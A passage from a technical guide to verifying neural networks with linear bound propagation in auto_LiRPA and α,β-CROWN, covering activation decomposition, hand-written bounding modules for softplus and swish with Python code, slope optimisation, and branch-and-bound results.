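Paulsen and Wang also ran POPQORN, a verifier with handcrafted bounds for LSTM products, on the same network. POPQORN bounds each product as a whole and uses gradient descent to find good planes. It certified 0.93, the same as decomposition, and took 1,517 seconds to decomposition's 37. For products of separate variables, then, handcrafted bounds gained nothing on this test. (In this second comparison LinSyn's share is 0.90 instead of 0.91. The paper's claim that LinSyn is at least as accurate as POPQORN doesn't fit either number.)

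A later result suggests the same. On an MNIST classifier that reads each image as a sequence of seven strips, Shi and colleagues verified 82 of 100 images with α,β-CROWN before any branching, compared with 63 for PROVER, a verifier made for recurrent networks. This is weaker evidence about decomposition because α,β-CROWN also adjusts its relaxations to tighten the output bound.

### A chain of operations can also be loose

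The Log-Log rows show that decomposition can also do badly when the input appears only once. Log-Log is a sigmoid-shaped function made of two nested exponentials. (The paper prints it as 1 − e^(e^(−x)), which is negative for every x. The intended function is presumably 1 − e^(−e^x).) Replacing the sigmoid with Log-Log in the LSTM reduced the share certified by decomposition from 0.93 to 0.16, while LinSyn still certified 0.82.

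A calculation on [−2, 2] shows how this can happen. Suppose we bound each exponential above by the line through its end points and below by the tangent at the middle of its interval. The inner exponential ranges from 0.14 to 7.39, so the outer one has to be bounded over an interval more than seven units wide. Composing the lines gives

0.12x + 0.23 ≤ 1 − e^(−e^x) ≤ 0.04x + 0.98 (rounded)

These lines are 0.75 apart on average. The function itself is S-shaped, and Luna's method for drawing a sigmoid's lines gives lines only 0.14 apart on average.

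When an activation is split, the inner operation can produce a wide range of values even if the final output stays between 0 and 1. The verifier then has to relax the outer function over that whole range. The function's curvature there loosens the bounds, and the error from relaxing the inner operation loosens them further.

### What has changed since 2022

According to Shi and colleagues, the GELU relaxation since added to auto_LiRPA has an adjustable lower line. If the input interval straddles zero, the upper line joins the curve's end points and the lower line is a tangent. Binary search finds the range of points where a tangent stays below the whole curve, and slope optimisation then picks a point in that range.

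They tested it on CIFAR-10 with three four-layer GELU networks, with 100, 200 or 500 neurons per layer, and pixel changes of up to 1/255. For each network they used 100 images that plain CROWN had failed to verify and for which an attack had found no counterexample. α,β-CROWN verified 44, 33 and 27 of them before any branching. These numbers can't be compared with Paulsen and Wang's, because the networks and the choice of images differ, and plain CROWN was already using a GELU relaxation when it failed. Still, the results show that the tool no longer fails almost completely, as it did in 2022.

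That holds only if the operator count shows GELU as a single node, because the verifier may still bound an expanded GELU piece by piece.

For swish, the adjustable weights for products should give better results than in 2022, but the limit of about −0.25 at the midpoint remains for a decomposed swish on [−1.5, 5.5]. Optimisation software has instead treated such activations as single operators. PSORLab's *Currently Supported Operators*, the operator list of a library for McCormick relaxations, includes both `gelu` and `swish`, although the library could build swish from simpler operators. The developers probably wanted to avoid the same looseness.

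### When decomposition is good enough

Decomposition takes no programming and its bounds are sound, so it is the right first attempt. If the verifier proves the property, the loose relaxations don't matter and there is no reason to write a bounding module.

If the verifier returns "unknown", the activation's formula and the widths of the pre-activation intervals give a good idea of whether the activation is the cause. Decomposition is usually good enough if each variable appears only once and no operation stretches its input over a wide range, as in the gates of a standard LSTM. It is also good enough for most formulas when the intervals are narrow. For swish, decomposition causes little trouble at a width of 1 but a great deal at a width of 7. The activation probably needs its own module if many intervals are several units wide and the formula either uses the input twice or nests fast-growing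 functions such as exponentials.

A direct check is to bound the activation alone over one of the wide intervals that occur in the network. With the same imports as in the earlier auto_LiRPA script, this does it for swish on [−1.5, 5.5]:

```python
class Swish(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return x * torch.sigmoid(x)

x0 = torch.full((1, 1), 2.0)                     # middle of the interval
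model = BoundedModule(Swish(), x0)
box = PerturbationLpNorm(norm=np.inf, eps=3.5)   # half its width
x = BoundedTensor(x0, box)
lb, ub = model.compute_bounds(x=(x,), method="backward")
```

If the library uses the planes from the calculation above, `lb` should be about −1.3 and `ub` about 5.5. Evaluating swish at a few thousand points in the interval gives a true range of −0.28 to 5.48, so those bounds are much too loose at the lower end. Comparing ranges this way can reveal loose lines but can't prove that lines are tight, since two lines can reach the right extremes and still be far from the curve in between.

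Mish, which is x·tanh(ln(1 + e^x)), repeats its input and chains several nonlinear steps, both of which can loosen the bounds when the function is split into simpler operations. A 2026 comparison found that splitting Mish was slow and gave loose bounds. The alternatives for such functions are to derive the upper and lower bounding lines by hand or to have a program derive them.

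## Writing a bounding module by hand

Softplus, ln(1 + e^x), is a smooth relative of ReLU and a good first function to bound by hand, because a single property of the curve gives both lines. Li and colleagues' operator table doesn't list it, but it does list `exp`, `log` and `add`, so a verifier can decompose it. ONNX's *Softplus*, the exchange format's definition of the operator, gives the same decomposition: an exponential, an addition and a logarithm. On [−2, 2], bounding the exponential and the logarithm by secants and midpoint tangents, as for Log-Log, gives

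0.28x + 0.37 ≤ ln(1 + e^x) ≤ 0.38x + 1.56 (rounded)

These lines are 1.20 apart on average. Treating softplus as a whole brings the gap down to 0.43.

### Two lines for a convex function

Softplus is convex because its slope, sigmoid(x), never decreases as x increases. Over [l, u], the curve therefore never rises above its secant, the straight line through the two end points, and never falls below any of its tangents. The secant is a linear upper bound, and any tangent is a linear lower bound.

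On [−2, 2], softplus rises from 0.127 to 2.127, so the secant has slope 0.5 and height 1.127 at zero. For the lower line we still have to choose a tangent. The area under a straight line over [l, u] is its height at the midpoint times the width of the interval. No sound lower line can be higher than the curve at the midpoint, and the tangent at the midpoint is exactly as high as the curve there, so it has the largest area. Here the midpoint is 0, where softplus is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and its slope is 0.5:

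0.5x + 0.693 ≤ ln(1 + e^x) ≤ 0.5x + 1.127

The lines are parallel only because the interval is symmetric around zero. The second derivative of softplus never exceeds 1/4, so the average gap between the lines is at most w²/32 for an interval of width w. This limit is about 0.03 for an interval of width 1, but on [−10, 10] the gap is 4.3.

### Keeping the activation whole

auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* page announces three steps for adding an operator and then lists four:

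1. Write a `torch.autograd.Function` that computes the activation and has a `symbolic` method.
2. Write a PyTorch module that calls it through `.apply()`.
3. Write a `Bound` class with the bounding rules.
4. Pass a dictionary that links the operator's name to this class as `custom_ops`.

The first two steps make the activation appear in the graph as one node. In PyTorch, a `Function` defines a new operation and its derivative, and *Extending torch.autograd* specifies a separate `Function` subclass for each operation.

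```python
import numpy as np
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F
from torch import nn
from auto_LiRPA import BoundedModule, BoundedTensor, PerturbationLpNorm
from auto_LiRPA.bound_ops import Bound

class SoftplusOp(torch.autograd.Function):
    @staticmethod
    def symbolic(g, x):
        return g.op("custom::MySoftplus", x)     # the node's name

    @staticmethod
    def forward(ctx, x):
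        ctx.save_for_backward(x)
        return F.softplus(x)

    @staticmethod
    def backward(ctx, grad):
        x, = ctx.saved_tensors
        return grad * torch.sigmoid(x)

class MySoftplus(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return SoftplusOp.apply(x)
```

The `backward` method here computes ordinary gradients and is unrelated to backward bound propagation. It is needed for training and for any attack that follows gradients through the original model.

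The node takes its name from `g.op`, whatever the Python class is called. In Debian's copy of PyTorch's test file *test_custom_ops.py*, a `Function` called `MyRelu` becomes a node called `Relu`. If PyTorch finds no usable `symbolic` method, the export stops with "Couldn't export Python operator", the error a user describes in the PyTorch forum post *ONNX exporter RuntimeError*. That user's `symbolic` method builds the operation from standard nodes such as `Add` and `Mul`. This wouldn't suit our purpose, because the verifier would get the decomposed form again.

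PyTorch also has a newer function, `torch.onnx.ops.symbolic`, which puts a custom ONNX node directly into an exported model. auto_LiRPA's instructions describe only the `Function` route, so that route is safer here.

### The Bound class for softplus

The interface is the one described earlier, with `relax` as an extra helper that returns the slope and constant of each line.

```python
class BoundMySoftplus(Bound):
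    def __init__(self, *args, **kwargs):
        super().__init__(*args, **kwargs)
        self.requires_input_bounds = [0]

    def forward(self, x):
        return F.softplus(x)

    def interval_propagate(self, *v):
        l, u = v[0][0], v[0][1]
        return F.softplus(l), F.softplus(u)      # softplus is increasing

    def relax(self, l, u):
        m = (l + u) / 2
        s_lo = torch.sigmoid(m)                  # tangent at the midpoint
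        c_lo = F.softplus(m) - s_lo * m
        fl, fu = F.softplus(l), F.softplus(u)
        s_up = (fu - fl) / (u - l).clamp(min=1e-6)
        c_up = torch.maximum(fl - s_up * l, fu - s_up * u)
        return s_lo, c_lo, s_up, c_up

    def bound_backward(self, last_lA, last_uA, *x, **kwargs):
        s_lo, c_lo, s_up, c_up = self.relax(x[0].lower, x[0].upper)

        def one_side(A, s_pos, c_pos, s_neg, c_neg):
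            if A is None:
                return None, 0
            pos, neg = A.clamp(min=0), A.clamp(max=0)
            new_A = pos * s_pos + neg * s_neg
            const = (pos * c_pos + neg * c_neg).flatten(2).sum(-1)
            return new_A, const

        lA, lbias = one_side(last_lA, s_lo, c_lo, s_up, c_up)
        uA, ubias = one_side(last_uA, s_up, c_up, s_lo, c_lo)
        return [(lA, uA)], lbias, ubias
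```

The two calls to `one_side` apply the sign rule from earlier, and the call for the upper bound swaps the lines. The method returns a list with one pair of coefficient tensors per input node (here a single pair), followed by the two constants.

The line for `c_up` handles the case l = u, where the plain secant formula divides zero by zero. With the clamp, the slope becomes 0 and the constant becomes softplus(u), which gives a sound upper line. More generally, softplus(x) − s·x is convex for any slope s, so it is largest at one of the end points. Using the larger end value as the constant therefore makes the upper line sound for any slope, apart from rounding.

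Two lines in the constructor deal with gaps in the documentation. auto_LiRPA's *API Usage* says to pass `device` as a fifth argument to `super().__init__`, but the signature on the same page has no such argument. The constructor forwards `*args` and `**kwargs`, which works either way. The page also says that `x[0].lower` and `x[0].upper` hold the pre-activation bounds, but not how a class requests them. The line `requires_input_bounds = [0]` is meant to follow the convention of the library's built-in activations. If a run stops because `lower` is missing, the files in `auto_LiRPA/operators` in the installed copy show what that version expects.

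Forward mode would need a `bound_forward` method too. It receives the coefficients `lw` and `uw` and the constants `lb` and `ub` of the linear functions that bound the softplus's input. Both softplus lines have positive slopes, so the new lower function is `s_lo` times the old one plus `c_lo`, and the upper function works the same way. `lw` has an extra dimension for the network's inputs, directly after the batch dimension, so the slopes need an `unsqueeze(1)` before the multiplication.

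### A test network with a negative weight

The network below applies softplus to h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2, and outputs the sum and difference of the results.

```python
class Net(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.w1 = nn.Linear(2, 2, bias=False)
        self.w2 = nn.Linear(2, 2, bias=False)
        self.act = MySoftplus()
        W = torch.tensor([[1., 1.], [1., -1.]])
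        self.w1.weight.data, self.w2.weight.data = W, W.clone()

    def forward(self, x):
        return self.w2(self.act(self.w1(x)))

net, x0 = Net(), torch.zeros(1, 2)
ops = {"MySoftplus": BoundMySoftplus,
       "custom::MySoftplus": BoundMySoftplus}
model = BoundedModule(net, x0, custom_ops=ops)
x = BoundedTensor(x0, PerturbationLpNorm(norm=np.inf, eps=1.0))
lb, ub = model.compute_bounds(x=(x,), method="backward")
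```

The dictionary has two keys because the example in auto_LiRPA's instructions uses a bare name, while the exported node also carries the prefix `custom::`.

With both inputs in [−1, 1], h1 and h2 lie in [−2, 2], and substituting the two lines gives these bounds:

| Output | Intervals | Backward, with the module | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum | [0.254, 4.254] | [0.386, 3.254] | [0.627, 2.820] |
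| difference | [−2, 2] | [−1.434, 1.434] | [−1.434, 1.434] |

The test includes the difference to catch a module that ignores the sign of a coefficient when choosing between the upper and lower lines. If the module always used the upper line for an upper bound, the constants would cancel and the upper bound on the difference would be 1, which is too low because the difference is 1.434 at x1 = x2 = 1. The sum would not reveal this error because all its coefficients are positive.

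The softplus formula appears in both the `Function` and the `Bound` class, and the proof applies to the copy in the `Bound` class. `torch.allclose(net(x0), model(x0))` compares the two copies at one point, and the comparison is worth repeating on a batch of random inputs. Both copies can also be checked against the values ONNX lists for softplus at −1, 0 and 1, which are 0.3133, 0.6931 and 1.3133.

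auto_LiRPA's instructions for making the operator permanent are to put the `Function` and the `Bound` class into `auto_LiRPA/operators`, add the name to `bound_op_map.py` and submit a pull request. The README, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, recommends installing with `pip install -e .` for this kind of work so that source changes take effect directly. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), α,β-CROWN still bases its bound propagation on auto_LiRPA, so it should be able to use an operator added this way.

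### Functions that change curvature

Many activations are convex on one part of their domain and concave (with a falling slope) on another. Li and colleagues show the usual treatment for sine between −π and π. Sine is concave to the right of zero, so the secant is the lower line and a tangent is the upper one. It is convex to the left of zero, where the lines are chosen as for softplus. If the interval includes points on both sides of zero, they use tangents for both lines.

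A more general method is to pick a slope s and then compute the constant. The best constant is the smallest value of f(x) − s·x on [l, u] for a lower line and the largest value for an upper line. Each occurs at an end point or at an interior point where the curve has slope s. A module that checks all these points gives sound lines for any s.

Deriving bounds by hand takes effort. Paulsen and Wang remark that the handcrafted bounds for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, pooling and LSTM gates each merited a publication, and that a later paper nearly tripled the precision of the sigmoid and tanh bounds just by tightening them. Published results can help for some functions. *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions* (Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber, 2022) constructs convex functions below common activations and concave functions above them. Any tangent to such a convex function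 is a sound linear lower bound for the activation.

### Swish from a symmetry

For swish, a short piece of algebra avoids most of this. Since sigmoid(x) − 1 = −sigmoid(−x),

swish(x) − x = x·(sigmoid(x) − 1) = −x·sigmoid(−x) = swish(−x)

Swish has a minimum of about −0.279, so swish(x) ≥ −0.279 for every x. Because swish(x) = x + swish(−x), it also satisfies swish(x) ≥ x − 0.279.

On [−1.5, 5.5], the secant is about 0.822x + 0.959. Swish isn't convex on this whole interval, because its curvature changes at about ±2.4, so the secant needs a separate check. Up to 2.4 the curve is convex, and it is on or below the secant at both −1.5 and 2.4, so it stays below in between. From 2.4 on it is concave. At 5.5 it meets the secant with slope 1.02, which is steeper than the secant's 0.82, so it approaches the line from below. The secant is therefore a sound upper line. (Code that uses these rounded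 numbers should have 0.960 as the constant, because with 0.959 the line falls 0.0004 below the curve at −1.5.)

The area between two lines is the gap at the midpoint, x = 2, times the width, 7.

| Lower line | Upper line | Area |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15x − 0.495 (decomposed) | 0.825x + 0.96 (decomposed) | 23.8 |
| −0.279 | secant | 20.2 |
| x − 0.279 | ReLU's upper line, 0.786x + 1.179 | 7.2 |
| x − 0.279 | secant | 6.2 |
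| 1.063x − 0.370 | secant | 5.9 |

The last row gives the smallest possible area. Its lower line passes through the curve's right end point and touches the curve near x = 1.66, a point that a module would have to find by numerical search. The line x − 0.279 needs no search and comes within 5% of that area. Nearly all the improvement over decomposition comes from the lower line.

The row with ReLU's upper line gives a module that is sound on every interval. Swish is never above ReLU and, by the two lower bounds, never more than 0.279 below it. So any upper line for ReLU also works for swish, and any lower line for ReLU works after subtracting 0.279.

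```python
class BoundMySwish(BoundMySoftplus):
    def forward(self, x):
        return F.silu(x)                         # PyTorch's name for swish

    def interval_propagate(self, *v):
        l, u = v[0][0], v[0][1]
        fl, fu = F.silu(l), F.silu(u)
        dip = (l < -1.278) & (u > -1.279)        # minimum inside [l, u]
        lo = torch.where(dip, torch.full_like(l, -0.2785),
                         torch.minimum(fl, fu))
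        return lo, torch.maximum(fl, fu)

    def relax(self, l, u):
        s_lo = (l + u > 0).to(l.dtype)           # slope 0 or 1
        c_lo = torch.full_like(l, -0.2785)
        rl, ru = F.relu(l), F.relu(u)
        s_up = (ru - rl) / (u - l).clamp(min=1e-6)
        c_up = torch.maximum(rl - s_up * l, ru - s_up * u)
        return s_lo, c_lo, s_up, c_up
```

`bound_backward` stays as it was. Swish also needs its own `Function`, with a new node name and its own derivative.

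This version is loose on narrow intervals, where its lines remain at least 0.28 apart. On [1, 2], decomposition gives a smaller average gap of 0.09. The softplus recipe, with the secant above and the midpoint tangent below, fixes this when l and u both lie between −2.39 and 2.39, where swish is convex. It leaves a gap of 0.02 on [1, 2]. A `torch.where` on that condition can choose between the two rules for each neuron.

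Bounding lines with an area this close to the minimum should improve on decomposition about as much as LinSyn did on Paulsen and Wang's swish networks, and computing them takes only a few arithmetic operations per neuron.

The same algebra works for both the exact GELU and its tanh approximation. GELU never falls below about −0.17, so x − 0.171 and −0.171 are lower lines on every interval.

### Mistakes that stop the run or produce NaN

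| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Key in `custom_ops` doesn't match the node's name | `BoundedModule` reports an unsupported operator |
| No check for `None` in `bound_backward` | error as soon as a user requests only one of the two bounds |
| Secant slope computed without a clamp, and l = u | NaN in the output bounds |
| Exponential overflows on a wide interval | infinite or NaN bounds |
| Constants not summed over the neurons | shape error, or a wrong bound if the sizes happen to match |

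The case l = u is common in real networks. It occurs when an input isn't perturbed, or when every neuron feeding into a given neuron has a fixed value. One such neuron is enough to spoil every output that depends on it.

Writing softplus as `torch.log(1 + torch.exp(x))` causes the same overflow as the exponential formula for tanh, but `F.softplus` avoids it. Another forum thread, *Gradients for torch.nn.functional.softplus() are numerically unstable*, reports errors in the gradients of `F.softplus` for large negative inputs. The code above uses `torch.sigmoid` for the slope and for the `Function`'s gradient, so these errors could matter only when someone differentiates through the bounds, as in training. Very wide intervals also lose precision, even without overflow. Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floats are 0.06 apart, so the constant term of a line can be wrong by that much.

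Shape errors are easy to miss with a batch size of 1, because PyTorch silently stretches dimensions of size 1 to fit. The code above assumes that the coefficient tensor's dimensions are outputs, batch and neurons, in that order. Printing `last_lA.shape` for a network with 2 outputs, a batch of 3 inputs and 5 neurons shows whether this is right. In convolutional networks, `clamp` can also fail because the coefficients can be in a compressed form that isn't an ordinary tensor. Setting `bound_opts={"conv_mode": "matrix"}` should turn off this compression, but it uses more memory.

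### Mistakes that leave a plausible number

An unsound line usually gives a bound that looks better than it should, with no error message. Unsound lines most often come from a rule that holds on only part of the range. *Beyond ReLU*, an online guide to verifying networks with modern activations, wrongly describes the sigmoid as concave to the left of zero and convex to the right, when the reverse is true, and recommends the secant as the upper line on every interval. On [0, 4], that secant is 0.74 at the midpoint, where the sigmoid is 0.88. For Swish, the secant was sound on [−1.5, 5.5], but on [2, 20] it is 0.08 below the curve at x = 3.

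The midpoint tangent fails in the same way when the function is not convex on the whole interval. For swish on [−1.5, 5.5], the tangent at 2 reaches 5.58 at the right end, where the curve is at 5.48.

Rules that search for the point where a line from one end of the interval touches the curve have trouble when that point lies outside the interval. For sine on [−0.1, 3], the lower line from the right end touches the curve at about −1.3. Using that line is sound but loose. Moving the tangent point to the nearest end, −0.1, is unsound because the resulting line reaches 2.98 at x = 3, where sine is 0.14. The lower line on this interval should be the secant, so the rule of using tangents for both lines whenever the interval includes zero needs an exception.

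Interval bounds taken only from the end points fail for swish, as they do for sine. On [−3, 0], swish is −0.14 at −3 and 0 at 0, but it dips to −0.28 in between. Missing this minimum makes the bounds false. *Beyond ReLU* warns that it makes them too loose, which would be a less serious error.

Approximate formulas can also break soundness. TorchLean's *Supplemental Activation Operators*, part of a library that proves properties of bound propagation, warns that its short Taylor approximations of exp, log, tanh and sigmoid aren't guaranteed bounds. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 is below e^x for positive x but above it for negative x, so it isn't a lower bound on any interval that includes negative numbers.

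All of these show up when a script compares the lines with the curve at a few thousand points, if it tries many intervals, including narrow ones, very wide ones, and ones that barely cross a point where the curvature changes.

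## Tightening an inconclusive result

When loose bounds are the likely cause of an "unknown", the first step is to run an attack, because tighter bounds can't prove a false property. If the attack finds nothing, there are several ways to tighten the bounds, which require different capabilities from a bounding module.

### Slope optimisation

Since ReLU's lower line αv is sound for any α in [0, 1], a verifier can search for the α that gives the best bound on the output. Take the two-input network again, but subtract x1 from its output:

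w = ReLU(h1) + ReLU(h2) − x1

The lower bound on w uses the lower lines of both ReLUs. With slopes α₁ and α₂,

w ≥ α₁(x1 + x2) + α₂(x1 − x2) − x1 = (α₁ + α₂ − 1)x1 + (α₁ − α₂)x2

If both slopes equal α, this is (2α − 1)x1, and its smallest value on the square is −|2α − 1|. Setting α to 0 or 1 gives −1, and so does using 0 for one neuron and 1 for the other. So a rule that picks 0 or 1 for each neuron, as auto_LiRPA's default does, can't give a lower bound above −1. Setting α to 0.5 gives 0, which is the exact minimum because w is 0 at x1 = x2 = 0.

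Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, find the slopes by projected gradient steps, a method now known as α-CROWN. The verifier computes the bound, differentiates it with respect to every α, and moves each α a little in the direction that raises the bound. If an α leaves [0, 1], the verifier moves it back to the nearest end. The search can stop at any time and still return a sound bound, because every slope it tries is sound. (The paper's formula for the lower bound takes a minimum over α, where it should take a maximum.)

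With the imports, `Toy`, `x0` and `box` from the first auto_LiRPA script, the example looks like this:

```python
class Tilted(Toy):
    def forward(self, x):
        return super().forward(x) - x[:, :1]     # subtract x1

opts = {"optimize_bound_args": {"iteration": 40, "lr_alpha": 0.1}}
model = BoundedModule(Tilted(), x0, bound_opts=opts)
x = BoundedTensor(x0, box)
lb, ub = model.compute_bounds(x=(x,), method="CROWN-Optimized")
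```

`lb` should be close to 0, compared with −1 for `method="backward"`. auto_LiRPA's default learning rate is 0.5, which is large for a quantity between 0 and 1, though it shrinks by 2% at each step. The option `stop_criterion_func` can end the search as soon as the bound is good enough for the proof.

### Optimising the hidden bounds too

Given fixed pre-activation bounds, the best slopes give the same output bound as a linear program that uses both lower lines of every ReLU. Xu, Zhang and colleagues cite this as an earlier result and add that α-CROWN can do better than such a program. The pre-activation bounds of later layers also depend on the slopes, so gradient steps can tighten them too. A linear program has to keep these bounds fixed, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear.

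To see the difference, add one more layer and bound ReLU(w) − w from above. The true value is always 0, since w is never negative. With slopes of 0, the verifier only knows that w lies in [−1, 2], so ReLU(w) gets the upper line (2/3)(w + 1), and

ReLU(w) − w ≤ 2/3 − w/3

Plain CROWN then uses w ≥ −x1 and gets an upper bound of 1. Optimising the slopes in this last pass gives w ≥ 0 and lowers the bound to 2/3, which is also the bound the linear program gives. If the verifier also optimises the slopes used to compute the interval for w, the interval becomes [0, 2], the last ReLU is exact, and the bound is 0.

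By default, auto_LiRPA optimises only the last layer's bounds. Setting `fix_intermediate_layer_bounds` to `False` in `optimize_bound_args` also optimises the hidden layers' bounds, which takes more time and memory.

Optimising the slopes can greatly increase the number of inputs verified, even without splitting. Shi and colleagues tested a tanh network with six layers of 100 neurons on the first 100 MNIST test images, with pixel changes of up to 0.006. Plain CROWN verified 18 images, and α,β-CROWN with adjustable slopes but no splitting verified 65. The gain was smaller on a sigmoid network of the same size, from 53 to 62.

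### A family of lines instead of one pair

Slope optimisation only works if the module offers a choice. The softplus module from the previous section always returns the tangent at the midpoint, so there is nothing to adjust. But a tangent at any other point of [l, u] would be sound too, so the position of the tangent point can play the part of α:

```python
pos = torch.tensor(0.5, requires_grad=True)      # 0: tangent at l, 1: at u

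class BoundSliding(BoundMySoftplus):
    def relax(self, l, u):
        _, _, s_up, c_up = super().relax(l, u)
        t = l + pos * (u - l)
        s_lo = torch.sigmoid(t)
        return s_lo, F.softplus(t) - s_lo * t, s_up, c_up

ops = {"MySoftplus": BoundSliding, "custom::MySoftplus": BoundSliding}
model = BoundedModule(net, x0, custom_ops=ops)
x = BoundedTensor(x0, PerturbationLpNorm(norm=np.inf, eps=1.0))
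opt = torch.optim.Adam([pos], lr=0.05)
for _ in range(50):
    lb, ub = model.compute_bounds(x=(x,), method="backward")
    opt.zero_grad()
    (-lb[0, 0]).backward()                       # raise the first lower bound
    opt.step()
    with torch.no_grad():
        pos.clamp_(0, 1)
```

Here `net` is the softplus test network, and its first output is the sum of two softplus values. With the midpoint tangent, the lower bound on this sum is 0.386. The loop should move the tangent point from 0 to about −1, which raises the bound to 0.627, the true minimum. The second output is the difference of the two values, and the midpoint tangent is already best for it. A full implementation would therefore keep a separate tangent point for each neuron and each output.

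Every member of the family must be sound, since the search can end on any of them, and the lines must change smoothly enough with the parameter for the gradient to be useful.

For sine, Shi and colleagues use the secant as a fixed line if it is a sound bound. Otherwise they use a tangent and adjust the point where it touches the curve. When the interval contains several peaks and troughs, they find the allowed range for this point on the lower line by binary search. The ends of the range are the points whose tangents pass through the curve's left and right end points. Since sine repeats, they shift each end of the interval by a multiple of 2π and search within a single period.

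### Splitting the input region

If the best slopes still aren't good enough, the next option is branch and bound. α,β-CROWN has two common rules for choosing which input to split. The simple rule cuts the longest side of the box in half. The other uses the linear lower bound a·x + b from the last pass and cuts the input with the highest score

|aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ)

where [lᵢ, uᵢ] is the range of input i. The score is the amount by which the linear bound changes across that side of the box.

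For the property y < 2.75 on the toy network, CROWN's bound y ≤ x1 + 2 gives 2.75 − y ≥ 0.75 − x1. The score is 2 for x1 and 0 for x2, so the rule cuts x1. The upper bounds on y in the two halves are then 2.67 and 1.33, as before. Cutting x2 would also prove the property, because the upper bound would be 2.67 in both halves. But for the stricter property y < 2.6, cutting x1 leaves one box undecided, while cutting x2 leaves two. Li and colleagues usually prefer the score to the simple rule, though they note that it doesn't always help.

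The computation needed for input splitting grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each input's range in two produces 1,024 boxes for 10 inputs and about a billion for 30.

Input splitting requires no new code in a module, but the module's lines must get closer to the curve as the interval narrows. The softplus module's lines do, but those of the simple swish module don't. Even on a tiny box, the gap of 0.28 between the swish lines can add an error of 0.28 times the neuron's weight in the output, and further splitting won't remove it. The rule for narrow intervals from the previous section avoids this problem.

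### Splitting at a neuron

For images, α,β-CROWN usually splits at a neuron instead, so that its ReLU is exact in both cases.

Splitting into three cases proves y < 2.75 on the toy network. When h1 < 0, y ≤ 0.5·h2 + 1, which is at most 2. When h1 ≥ 0, y ≤ h1 + 0.5·h2 + 1, and this bound can still reach 3. Splitting the second case again at h2 gives an upper bound of 2 on both parts.

Making the ReLUs exact isn't always enough. Consider w ≥ 0 again, and split at both neurons:

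| Case | w | Lower bound over the whole square |
|---|---|---|
| h1 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ 0 | x1 | −1 |
| h1 ≥ 0, h2 < 0 | x2 | −1 |
| h1 < 0, h2 ≥ 0 | −x2 | −1 |
| h1 < 0, h2 < 0 | −x1 | −1 |

No ReLU is left to relax, yet all four bounds are −1, no better than before the split. In the last case, for example, h1 and h2 are both negative, so x1 is negative and −x1 is positive. But the verifier takes the minimum over the whole square, including points outside this case. Xu, Zhang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with plain bound propagation is incomplete for this reason.

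They restore completeness by calling a linear program, which does include the conditions, once the list of undecided cases gets long. β-CROWN, the method that α,β-CROWN uses, builds the conditions into bound propagation. Since h1 and h2 are negative in the last case, adding positive multiples of them can only lower the expression:

w = −x1 ≥ −x1 + β₁·h1 + β₂·h2, for any β₁, β₂ ≥ 0

With β₁ = β₂ = 0.5, the right side is −x1 + x1 = 0, so w ≥ 0 in this case. The same values work in the other three cases, with a minus sign for each neuron that isn't negative. As *Closing the Loop* describes, the verifier optimises the β values together with the slopes. The code around the modules does this, so a module only has to return lines for the narrower interval.

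Splitting N ReLUs can produce up to 2^N cases (*Learning to Split*, 2025), so the choice of which neuron to split matters. A good split also tightens the bounds of other neurons, some of which may then not need splitting. α,β-CROWN's default rule for choosing ReLUs is filtered smart branching (FSB). According to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), FSB uses a quick score to shortlist candidates, then tries one split on each.

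This kind of search can finish sooner with fast, fairly loose bounds than with slow, tight ones. In 2020, Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested their method on three small ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, with a limit of one hour per property. On the deepest network, it averaged 82 seconds and timed out on 1.6% of the properties, while the best verifier based on linear programs averaged 1,846 seconds and timed out on 18.4%. For the hardest properties of the smallest network, the new method needed about 97,000 branches on average, a hundred times as many as the other verifier, but took half the time.

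### GenBaB: splitting at any nonlinear operator

The obvious place to split a ReLU's input interval is 0. On [−1, 3], splitting there makes the ReLU linear on both sides, but if the split is at the midpoint, 1, it still needs a relaxation on [−1, 1]. A smooth activation has no such point, because no split makes it exactly linear. GenBaB, a method by Shi and colleagues that is now part of α,β-CROWN, therefore has to choose where to split as well as which neuron to split.

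GenBaB calculates where to split intervals before verification starts. For an interval [l, u], it picks the point p that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on [l, p] and [p, u]. For an operator with one input, it does this for every interval between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01, about half a million in total, and stores the best p for each in a table. For operators with two inputs, such as products, the step is 0.1. During verification, GenBaB uses the entry for the closest interval, or the midpoint if the table has no valid entry. A poor entry only slows verification, because the two parts cover the whole interval for any p.

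Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network, 112 for a sine network, and about 12 minutes for LSTMs and vision Transformers. Each network needs only one table, however many properties the user checks.

To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates the bound after each possible split, because a full backward pass for every one would take too long. The verifier's first pass has already bounded each hidden neuron by linear functions of the network's input. GenBaB updates the relaxation right after the candidate neuron, then substitutes these stored functions to get a bound directly in terms of the input.

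Shi and colleagues ran most of their tests like the GELU tests described earlier, using CIFAR-10 images that plain CROWN could not verify and on which an attack had not succeeded. Each run had 300 seconds on one GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017.

| Network | Images | Verified without splitting | Verified with GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Tanh, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 25 | 49 |
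| Tanh, 6 layers of 100 | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| Sine, 4 layers of 500 | 100 | 4 | 22 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 500 | 100 | 27 | 39 |
| LSTM, 32 hidden neurons | 100 | 16 | 20 |
| Vision Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 72 |

The gains are large on the small feedforward networks and mostly shrink as the networks get wider or deeper. On the smaller sine network, nearly all of the gain comes from how neurons are chosen. A basic version, which always cuts at the midpoint and chooses neurons with an older score adapted from ReLU networks, verified 9 images. The new score raised this to 56, and adding the table of cutting points raised it to 60. The table mattered more for the smaller GELU network, where it raised the number from 74 to 82.

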